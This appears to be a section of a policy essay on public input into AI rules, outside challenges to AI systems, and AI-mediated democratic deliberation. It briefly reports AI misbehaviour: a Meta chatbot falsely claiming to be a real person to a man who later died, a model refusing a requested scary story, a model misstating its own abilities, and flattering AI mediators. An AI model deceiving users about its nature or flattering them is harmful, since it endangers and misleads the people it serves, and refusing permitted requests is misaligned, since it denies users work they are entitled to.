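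To find out how well training an assistant can preserve people's judgment, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different assistants for months instead of minutes. One group could use an ordinary assistant, another an assistant trained to preserve their judgment, and a third the ordinary assistant with regular feedback on how they use it. A fourth group, without an assistant, would be the baseline for λ. Detecting an effect as small as the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment would take about 400 people per group. At the end, everyone would work unaided for a while and then face some planted errors. The researchers would show participants their own results and ask whether they were content with how they had used AI.

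If people who were free to switch kept using the specially trained assistant and kept their skills, developers could provide most of the protection. If they went back to whichever chatbot gave the quickest answers and did worse as a result, schools and employers would have to do more. Some adults might recognize that they had lost a skill and still not want it back, which would be a good reason not to intervene.

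## Do public input and outside challenge change what AI developers do?

A developer could learn from such an experiment that its assistant weakens people's judgment and still keep selling it. People who trust institutions therefore need evidence that outsiders can get a developer to act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked samples of the public how their models should behave. Patients, workers, authors and campaigners have fought companies and public agencies over AI in the courts and the press. Both routes have led to changes, but few of them concern what AI does to people's beliefs and values.

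### A constitution written by 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write the principles for constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers by written rules. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that they recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population by age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trials without this filter had produced too many junk submissions.

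Participants used a version of Polis, the voting tool that Tang promotes, and had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start, seven based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, insults and proposals that this kind of training could not achieve, such as having the AI report crimes, which left 275 statements.

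The voters fell into two opinion groups. Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by Polis's consensus score, which multiplies the estimated support in each group, and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off was a score of 0.723, which a statement reaches with about 85 per cent support in both groups (0.85²). They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which left 75 principles. For example, "The AI must respect human autonomy" became "Choose the response that most respects human autonomy".

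Selecting statements for consensus removed the disagreements that matter most for autonomy. One statement put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers dropped them because neither had enough support in both groups. Nearly everyone can agree that a model should respect autonomy, but the constitution gives no guidance for cases where doing so conflicts with other values. Participants also never discussed the statements with each other, which makes the exercise closer to a poll than to a mini-public.

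### What the vote changed in the model

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same, so any consistent difference between the models should come from the constitutions. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

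| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias, nine kinds | Lower on all nine | Higher on all nine |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows use ratings like those in chess, where a 22-point lead means that people would prefer that model about 53 times in 100. The two-point gap in helpfulness could easily be due to chance. The clearest result is the fall in bias, which was comparatively large for disability, a subject the public had stressed. This is good evidence that the public's wishes can influence how a model behaves.

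Four of the 75 principles directly concern autonomy: the model should respect it, avoid controlling or leading people, encourage users to consult other sources, and act as a tool that does not dismiss human creativity and learning. Nobody tested whether the model followed them. Constitutional AI training uses one randomly chosen principle for each comparison, so these four would have applied to only about one comparison in 19.

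The sample answers suggest that rules written by the public can also have unintended effects. One principle favoured the response that is "least scary", and the model trained on it declined to tell a scary story about death when asked for one. Another favoured signs of learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model answered that it was designed to "continuously learn and improve", while the model trained on Anthropic's rules correctly answered that it could not. But the public's model explained why the moon landings were real, and Anthropic's refused to take a view. The researchers chose these examples to highlight differences, so the examples don't show how often either model behaved this way.

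When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights that came from this research. Anthropic wrote the much longer constitution of January 2026 itself, with comments from outside experts. That document discusses users' independence in far more detail than the public's four principles do, so Claude's current rules on autonomy seem to come more from Anthropic's staff than from the vote.

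### What OpenAI adopted and what it declined

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers instead of writing rules. Each person reviewed five to 20 requests on subjects where people disagree about what a model should do, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

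To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 rank the same answers using the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. Participants judged answers without reviewing the Spec, so the 80 per cent figure doesn't show that the public endorses it. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules, so it might agree with people even where the Spec gives little guidance.

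OpenAI then used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. A researcher read people's rankings and reasons, while a model searched for patterns and tested which new wording would bring the Spec closer to the rankings. The researcher noticed, for instance, that people would want a model to pick up on an indirect hint of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. The proposals then went to internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a software vendor's summary, sets out the results.

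| What participants favoured | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad or unspecified audience | Adopted | The existing rule was unclear |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Declined | It could allow individual targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and product development |

OpenAI's decision on tailored political content suggests that following public input does not always protect autonomy. Participants wanted a looser rule, but the company kept the stricter one because it feared mass manipulation. OpenAI points out, with some justification, that people judged each request in isolation, so they had no reason to consider what would happen if campaigns sent millions of such messages.

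But the evidence on persuasion suggests that OpenAI's distinction between tailored and general political messages is an odd one. Tailoring hardly increased persuasion in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so a general message may work nearly as well as a tailored one. The stronger argument for OpenAI's rule is that tailoring lets a campaign promise different things to different groups of voters without the groups finding out.

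OpenAI chose the requests, interpreted the answers and made the decisions, and it did not check the final proposals with participants. It also said that it was less likely to change the rules that rank highest in the Spec. OpenAI says that staff from across the company approve the final text and that public feedback has led to many changes since 2024. It had also attributed some of its changes in February 2025 to earlier pilot studies, which also involved about 1,000 people. It is hard to know how much the public influenced these changes, because OpenAI may already have favoured the suggestions it accepted.

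The study has had some consequences since. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that verified adults would be able to get erotica from ChatGPT that December, but OpenAI later postponed this. In January 2026, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released about 15,000 criteria that participants had written or rated for good answers to 986 requests. For a request about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, the condensed criteria include citing evidence from real trials and setting out the pros and cons so that users can form their own conclusion.

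Criteria like these are useful because anyone can check an answer against them. In a follow-up with 982 people and 140 of the requests, people preferred the answer that better met the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Hitzig and colleagues also scored several GPT-5 models, which generally met about two of the four condensed criteria for each request. The condensed lists favour the views of the majority because they leave out conflicting criteria. The full lists keep the conflicts, but often no single answer could satisfy them. OpenAI presents this work as a research tool and has not promised to train its models to meet the criteria.

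The requests drew partly on the Spec's rules against overstepping and against targeted political manipulation, so the study was fairly relevant to AI influence. But participants said which answers they liked, and people may like an answer that is changing their minds without their noticing.

### Meta's community forums

Meta gave people more opportunity to discuss the issues, in forums it ran with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which also worked on Taiwan's assembly. In the first forum, in December 2022, more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. In October 2023, another 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should advise and interact with people. They read briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts.

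This forum addressed influence more directly than the other two exercises. Majorities accepted that a chatbot could behave like a human, and that it could use past conversations to improve its answers, as long as people were informed. Meta said the results would inform its work but did not promise to follow them.

The forum's participants had accepted human-like chatbots only if people knew what they were talking to, but Meta's later conduct shows how little such a condition may achieve. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta rulebook that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Reuters also described a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man who died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly told him it was a real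 person.

In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to help choose the advertisements and posts they see. It told them in advance, so in a sense they were informed. But the forum had discussed using conversations to improve a chatbot's answers, and agreement to that does not cover advertising. The rule on children is stronger evidence, because Meta changed it in response to a few questions from a reporter after nearly two years of public consultation had not led it to do so.

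### Forty-three contests over AI

A single success for the press may not be typical. The broadest evidence on outside challenge comes from *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes. The researchers collected 87 candidate cases, after removing duplicates, from a public database of AI incidents, two earlier academic collections and news reports. They kept cases in which identifiable people made concrete demands of an identifiable company or agency, and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed no new patterns.

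The challengers were affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers and professional bodies, and regulators, often in combination. Affected individuals took part in 26 of the 43 cases but acted alone in only two. In one, Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about a fare, and the passenger won compensation. In the other, a customer accused McDonald's of collecting voiceprints at its drive-throughs but got nothing.

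Pi and colleagues group the institutions' responses into six kinds.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. |
| Deny or play down the harm | An executive of an eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing the harmful advice its chatbot had given. |
| Restrict who can challenge, or where | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company based in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it. |
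| Defend the system | Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the algorithm that set British students' exam grades "robust". |
| Keep information secret | Idaho claimed that the formula behind people's care budgets was a trade secret. |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon appealed against a €32 million French fine for monitoring workers and continued the practice meanwhile. |

Several of these arguments failed in the end, but answering them cost the challengers time and money.

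According to the paper's coding, the institution abandoned the system or the disputed feature in 16 of the 43 cases. Affected people got compensation or had a decision reversed in only seven. Challenges therefore seem to stop systems more often than they make up for the harm those systems did. These figures are not success rates for challenges in general, because databases and newspapers rarely record complaints that people drop after one unanswered letter.

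Few of the cases concern influence on what people think. Most are about decisions, surveillance, copyright or the use of AI in particular jobs. The closest is the campaign against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company that made a real change in how it treats vulnerable users, but only after one had died. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after a final conversation with one of its chatbots, and his mother sued that October. More families sued, and the attorney general of Texas opened an investigation. In October 2025, before any of the lawsuits had been resolved, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18.

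### Why some challenges succeed

Some challenges succeeded within weeks. In August 2020 an algorithm lowered nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades in Britain, and after a few days of protests the government went back to teachers' assessments. Four months later, Stanford's hospital system stopped using an algorithm that had left front-line doctors out of the first round of Covid vaccinations. In both cases the harm was obvious, everyone knew who was responsible, and there was an easy alternative.

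Publicity achieves less when change would be expensive for the institution. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Employees have also protested since 2021 against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. That contract prevents Google from withdrawing its services in response to a boycott, and the work has continued. A 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models had thousands of signatures and started a worldwide debate, but no developer paused in response.

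The effect of an outside challenge also depends on enforcement. Authors with a well-documented complaint sued Anthropic for training on pirated books, in a court that the company could not ignore. They won a settlement of at least $1.5 billion, and Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files. The complaints against Clearview AI were also well documented, and European regulators fined it a total of €95.7 million, but the company has largely avoided paying by arguing that it has no presence in Europe.

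Challengers who lack information about a system can make up for it by how they argue their case. When Idaho refused to reveal its care formula, the people whose budgets it had cut argued that they had been denied a fair chance to contest the cuts, so they did not need to prove that the formula was inaccurate. They sued in 2012, and in 2017 the state agreed to replace the formula. In March 2025 a court found the state's health department in contempt because it still had not done so.

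Pi and colleagues conclude that strength in one of these factors cannot make up for weakness in another, so a large coalition cannot replace a court with power over the company. That conclusion seems too strong, because it rests on 43 cases whose outcomes the researchers already knew when they looked for explanations. Character.AI also acted before any court had ordered it to. A better test would rate new disputes on these factors when they begin and check whether the ratings predict the outcomes.

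Victories can also be temporary. Google promised not to design AI for weapons after Project Maven, but dropped the promise in February 2025. The wider public does not always want what campaigners want. San Francisco banned its agencies from using facial recognition in 2019 after a campaign by 26 organisations, but in 2024 the city's voters made it easier for the police to adopt new surveillance tools.

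### How Robodebt survived its defeats

People can also win their individual cases while the system stays in use. In 2016, software sharply cut home care hours for nearly half the people in a state programme in Arkansas. The state made exceptions for people who sued, but it resisted a wider audit and did not replace the software until 2019.

Australia's Robodebt scheme did the same on a much larger scale. It used simple arithmetic, with no machine learning. From 2016 the government compared benefit payments with tax records to find people it had overpaid. The tax records showed annual income, but benefits depended on fortnightly income. If someone did not supply old payslips, the system could divide the annual figure evenly among 26 fortnights.

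Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging her income over the year would put it at A$1,000 a fortnight, even in the fortnights when she earned nothing. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$200, the system would calculate that she had been overpaid A$400 in each of 13 fortnights. She would get a demand for A$5,200 that she did not owe.

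People who appealed could win. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings. Decisions at that level were private and did not bind the government in other cases, so it could cancel a few debts and keep sending demands to everyone else.

Organised litigation was harder for the government to contain. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, supported two women who took the government to the Federal Court. The government cancelled one woman's debt before the court ruled on it. That November it announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and about a week later it conceded the other case. In a later class action, a judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A Royal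 Commission came too late to stop the scheme, but its 2023 report established how officials had ignored legal warnings. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

The tribunal had identified the flaw more than two years before the government gave up the method. A rule requiring agencies to publish such rulings and apply them to everyone in the same position could have saved most of that time. Similarly, an AI company that apologises to each user who complains about flattery, but doesn't change the model, concedes each complaint without fixing the problem for other users.

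### Who controls each route

| | Public input run by a company | Outside challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda | The company chooses the questions and removes unsuitable proposals | The challengers, within what the law and the press will take up |
| Who decides | The company | A court or regulator if one has authority, otherwise the company under pressure |
| Whether a response is owed | Only if the company promised one | Yes in court, usually not for petitions and protests |
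| Speed | Usually months | From days to more than a decade |

In the table, outside challenge does better than public input on agenda and authority, as Cohen and Suzor would predict. But public input doesn't require anyone to be harmed first. The Americans who asked for a model that encourages users to consult other sources did not need to prove that anyone had relied on it too much. Company consultations have also reached a broader range of people than lawsuits usually do, although participants mostly spoke as individuals, without deliberating together.

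A company can collect opinions quickly and then take as long as it likes to act on them, so a fast consultation does not necessarily bring fast change. Outside challenge works fastest when changing course costs the company little, and most changes to an assistant's rules cost little compared with abandoning a large contract. This is encouraging for campaigners who want, for example, a rule against guilt-tripping users who try to leave. They are likely to meet much more resistance if they demand a change that would reduce the time people spend with a product.

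### What would count as proof

To show that public input protects autonomy, researchers would have to link the public's wishes to the model's behaviour, and that behaviour to its effect on users. Huang and colleagues made most of the first link, and their pair of models would have been ideal for studying the second. They could have given both models the tests in *HumanAgencyBench*, which have 500 messages for each kind of behaviour. If each answer were scored as a pass or fail, the tests would probably have detected a difference of about nine percentage points. The researchers could also have trained a third model without the four principles on autonomy, to see whether those principles made any difference.

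The effect on users would take longer to measure. A developer could compare the two models in a trial of several months, like the one needed to test whether assistants weaken people's judgment. The developer would also have to show that public input had changed its plans. It could deposit its intended rules with an independent body before the consultation, and afterwards publish every proposal that won broad support, along with its decision on each one and the reasons. If it adopted only proposals that matched its original plans, the consultation would have had no influence.

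To study the effect of outside challenge, researchers should record disputes when they start and follow all of them, including those that never reach the news. They could then compare each challenged developer with similar unchallenged ones. If all of them changed their models at the same time, the cause might be new technology or a shared fear of regulation. Researchers should check again after several years, since both Google's promise and San Francisco's ban looked secure at first.

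A change in a company's rules is only an intermediate result. After Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to teenagers, some may have gone back to their friends, and others may have moved to a companion app with fewer safeguards. A study that followed them would need to find out which was more common and ask those who had used the chatbots without harm what they had lost.

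## Can public deliberation stay independent of AI?

A mini-public can depend on AI for part of its work even if it is independent of the company whose assistant it is judging. By Tang's account, Taiwan's 2024 assembly relied on AI in this way. Organisers can use AI to summarise, translate, moderate and draft reports, and members can ask a chatbot about the issue outside the sessions.

The main argument for using AI is that large-scale deliberation takes so much human labor. If a government wanted 100,000 people to deliberate for five hours in groups of ten, it would need 50,000 hours of human facilitation, and someone would then have to read what 10,000 groups had written. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) relate this to a "trilemma" described by the political scientist James Fishkin, in which wide participation, equal influence and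 careful discussion tend to undermine one another. Mini-publics, for example, give up wide participation. AI might make all three possible together. But it might also influence the deliberation that was supposed to check AI influence, and the result would then carry the authority of a public verdict.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The best-known experiments tested the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and named after Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 5,734 adults in the UK. Participants worked in groups, usually of five, but did not talk to one another. Each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

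One language model then wrote many candidate statements for the whole group. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicted how each member would rank the candidates, and the system used these predictions as votes in a simulated election. Members ranked the resulting statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system drafted revised statements in response, and members ranked those too. They then chose between the winning original and the winning revision. Each question took about 15 minutes.

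An invented example shows how the election can favour a compromise. Suppose the system predicts these rankings for five residents discussing the forest.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Build all the homes | Build fewer homes | Build none |
| Two | Build none | Build fewer homes | Build all the homes |
| One | Build fewer homes | Build all the homes | Build none |

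Building fewer homes beats each alternative by three votes to two, although only one resident ranks it first. But if the system misread that resident, who actually prefers building all the homes, that option should have won. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English. Members can correct an error when they vote, but only if the statement they would have preferred is among those they see.

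### What the experiments found

The researchers compared the system with human mediators by giving 75 groups a sixth member, whom they trained to write group statements and offered a bonus for winning. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length. However, the human mediators were not professionals, and outside readers saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised people's opinions.

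The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 percentage points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Agreement did not change among 372 other people who only read and rated one another's opinions, so reading other views was not enough. But the private mediation may have mattered more than the AI, because in an exploratory analysis groups converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won.

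In a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no evidence that groups moved towards the side that their statements favoured. That is reassuring, but the check measured only where each statement fell between "agree" and "disagree", so it could miss a slant in the choice of reasons or facts.

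The assembly heard no expert testimony, and the system does not check facts. According to a sample assessment of the system in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), organisers would need separate tools to inform participants. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues still treat it as an open question whether people would take part in good faith when a real decision was at stake.

### Objections to machine-made agreement

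MINT Research's *Letter in Science* (2025) summarises a reply by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suspect that participants may trust the system because they wrongly think its design is objective. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of democracy built into that design. Choosing what the system should maximise and how it should combine rankings means deciding what deliberation is for.

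*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's related argument that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record what members disagree about. This answers part of Mouffe's worry about consensus, but training a system to win endorsement does not specifically reward it for reporting a disagreement that members would rather not see.

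Private mediation also removes contact between opponents. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues accept that a fully digital process may build less trust and empathy, although it lets people state unpopular views without embarrassment.

AI can instead moderate live discussion, and results so far suggest that this doesn't make participants less satisfied. Tessler and colleagues cite a study by Gelauff and others in which participants rated automated moderation on Stanford's platform about as highly as human moderation. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) found that groups of three deciding how to divide money among charities were equally satisfied with and without an AI facilitator. But satisfaction is weak evidence of independence, since users also give high ratings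 to chatbot conversations that risk distorting their beliefs.

Using AI can also change who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people, especially AI sceptics, were less willing to join a deliberation that AI would facilitate. If sceptics made up 40 per cent of the population but accepted invitations half as often as everyone else, they would fill only 25 per cent of the seats. This is a particular problem for a forum on AI, which would lose many of the people most likely to object to the technology. Organisers could correct the imbalance with a quota based on people's attitudes to AI.

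### Summaries that drop minority views

A council that receives 1,000 written opinions may read only a summary of them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarize such opinions. For two of the study's questions, the researchers asked 1,000 Americans per question for their opinion and whether they thought it differed from most people's. Another model, trained on human judgments, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

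Every model represented self-described minority opinions less well. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs but was about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. It nearly disappeared when randomly picked opinions replaced the minority ones, so it did not come from comparing a small group with a large one. The gap's exact size is uncertain because the scoring model's judgments correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48).

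The Habermas Machine did better in its small groups. Minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average, and their opinions received a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Minority members probably got their views included by criticising the first statements, which people who only send an opinion to a council cannot do.

Larger forums may lose that advantage. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents among 100 tables of ten, combining the tables' statements in groups of ten, and then combining the ten results into one. Suppose 100 residents, spread randomly, share a concern, and each statement includes only concerns that come from at least three of its ten sources. About seven tables' statements would include the concern, but most likely none of the ten combined statements would. However, anyone can read the tables' statements and see where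 the concern disappeared.

### Framing by the model

An AI system can also influence members before they meet. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), Americans considered policies such as facial recognition, and an AI system prompted some of them to reflect before a group discussion. Their views moved by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale before the discussion, compared with 0.24 in the control group. The control group then moved more during the discussion, and the total change did not differ between the groups. The AI therefore shifted some of the change to a private conversation that other members could not hear or answer.

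Flattery is another risk. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compared AI and human mediators who prepared people for a negotiation. Affirming remarks appeared in 36.6 per cent of the AI's messages and 18.9 per cent of the human mediators' messages. Afterwards, people who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important to them, while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important. A mediator who makes everyone feel right can make compromise harder. The researchers then rewrote the AI's instructions to make it challenge people more. The study looked at negotiation, so the effect may be different in a public forum.

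Members may also consult a chatbot by themselves. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six leading models, most about policy and the rest about travel. The policy conversations tended to move average opinion in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. The travel conversations showed no such pattern. This suggests that consulting a chatbot that has not been instructed to persuade could help people reach conclusions they might also reach through discussion.

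But the chatbot conversations did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, whereas the original polls did. Half the topics concerned chatbots themselves, including how human they should seem, and 44 per cent of people who discussed these said the conversation had changed their views. Members of a forum on rules for chatbots could therefore get much of their thinking from chatbots, even if no company tried to influence the forum.

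Hewitt and colleagues propose deliberative polls as a standard for judging AI influence. That standard would be less useful if AI ran the polls, because the results could contain the influence researchers wanted to measure.

### Opinions that people did not write

Nobody knows what share of the opinions submitted to public forums is written by AI. The closest evidence comes from other political texts. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) found a significant and fast-growing amount of AI-generated text in parliamentary motions, and none of the texts it examined disclosed any use of AI. Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a Russian summary of the Guardian's reporting, quotes a senior caseworker for Britain's Labour Party who says AI helped write half of the emails her team receives. This is one person's estimate, and the emails are requests for help rather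 than contributions to a debate.

An opinion expressed with AI help can still be the person's own. An assistant may help a resident who struggles to write explain a view they have held for years. It becomes a problem when the assistant also supplies the view, as it did in the comment on the forest. The council cannot tell from the text alone whether the view came from the resident or the assistant.

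People can also use AI to game a forum. The Habermas Machine relies on people to state their opinions sincerely. In the example with five residents, suppose one of those who want all the homes exaggerates their opinion so that the system predicts they would rank the compromise last. The compromise then loses to building none, building none loses to building all, and building all loses to the compromise. This turns the compromise's clear win into a three-way tie. A chatbot could help people work out what to exaggerate.

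*Habermolt* (2026) takes delegation further by having AI representatives deliberate for people, because reading and replying take time that most people don't have. This would let a very wide range of people take part, but a representative can only argue from what it knows of its user's existing views. The user would miss the chance to change their mind after hearing an objection, which is much of the reason to deliberate.

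### Fabricated crowds

In October 2023 the British government consulted the public on smoking and youth vaping. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that the health department attributed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses to bots. Nearly all of the bot responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, while four in five valid respondents supported them. If every valid respondent answered that question, counting the bots would have cut support from 80 per cent to about 19 per cent.

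The bots failed, since the department excluded their responses and the ban went ahead. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that every suspicious response consisted only of multiple-choice answers, though the researchers could not independently check the department's classification. Simple software can tick boxes, so the case measures automated fraud but provides little evidence about language models. A language model could give each invented citizen a different story, which officials would find much harder to detect. There is no comparable measurement of crowds fabricated with AI.

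Fraudulent comments can also use real people's names. *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns* (Bowling, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general questioned many of the comments on an air quality permit for a large development. One resident said someone had submitted comments in favour under her name without her knowledge. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) similarly describes many seemingly fake comments opposing renewable energy. Neither account establishes that anyone used AI.

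All these cases involve consultations that anyone could answer. A mini-public is much harder to flood, because organisers choose whom to invite and can check who attends. But its members can still read fabricated comments and mistake them for public opinion.

### What organisers can do

The simplest safeguard is to let participants approve or reject any statement made in their name. In the 2024 experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time, so their criticisms evidently improved it. Organisers should ask participants not only whether they like the statement but also whether it includes their own view, and print any objections beside it. Approval is still an imperfect check because people often accept a confidently worded AI answer without much scrutiny.

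Organisers can also have several models summarise the same opinions and compare the results. This would reveal a slant found in only one model, but every model in the summary study underrepresented minorities, so agreement between models is weak evidence that a summary is fair. Comparing the summaries with the original opinions is a better test. If auditors read 60 randomly chosen contributions, they have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one that expresses a view held by one person in 20. They can then check whether the summary mentions that view.

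Such checks require open logs of the contributions, the model's instructions and version, and its rejected drafts. Tessler and colleagues would also show participants the system's predictions about them and let them correct mistakes. Organisers would need to remove names and other identifying details before publishing, which is difficult when people explain their opinions with stories from their own lives.

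*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports wider use of AI and recommends that researchers judge these systems by the quality of deliberation instead of users' satisfaction. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), political scientist David Altman recommends independent audits, public-interest AI platforms and watermarks (hidden marks in AI-made content). Watermarks would help least against people who mean to deceive, since they can use a model that doesn't add watermarks.

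Identity checks can limit each person to one response without attaching a name to it. One method is the blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in the early 1980s. The resident's phone picks a random number, m, and disguises it with another, r. The council confirms that the resident is on the electoral roll and signs the disguised number without seeing m. In a common version, e and n are public numbers and d is the council's secret key:

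(m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r (mod n)

The phone divides the result by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on m. The consultation accepts each signed number once, and the council cannot link the number to the resident. This would stop anyone from using bots to pose as thousands of citizens, but residents could still sell their signed numbers or paste in a chatbot's opinion. It would also exclude people who are missing from the roll unless they had another way to register.

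Organisers can keep some stages free of AI. Members could write down their first thoughts by hand, talk in person without their phones, and vote in private. People who need translation or help with writing could get it from human staff. These steps protect the deliberation itself, but members will still arrive with opinions they formed over months of using AI assistants at home.

### Swapping the model

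If a forum is independent of its AI, replacing the model should not change the forum's verdict. Researchers could test this by choosing people by lot and randomly assigning them to forums that discuss the same question but use one of two models known to lean in opposite directions. Participants would agree in advance to use an AI that might be biased and learn the details afterwards.

| Forum | Who moderates and summarises | Safeguards |
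|---|---|---|
| Human | Human facilitators with differing views | Participants approve the summary |
| Ordinary AI | Half the groups get each model | None |
| Protected AI | Half the groups get each model | Approval, open logs, and an opening discussion and final vote without AI |

Suppose 60 per cent of participants support a proposal when one model runs the ordinary forum and 50 per cent support it when the other model does. If the protected forum reduces that ten-point gap to one or two points, the safeguards work. Detecting a ten-point gap would take about 385 people with each model if participants made up their minds separately. But members of a group influence each other, so with groups of five and a modest correlation between members (0.2), it would take about 700 people, or 140 groups, with each model.

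The researchers should also ask minority members whether the summaries include their views, and survey everyone again some months later. Human facilitators have opinions too, so the researchers should measure how much the verdict depends on who runs the human forum. If switching facilitators changes the verdict as much as switching models does, removing AI would make deliberation more expensive without making it more independent.
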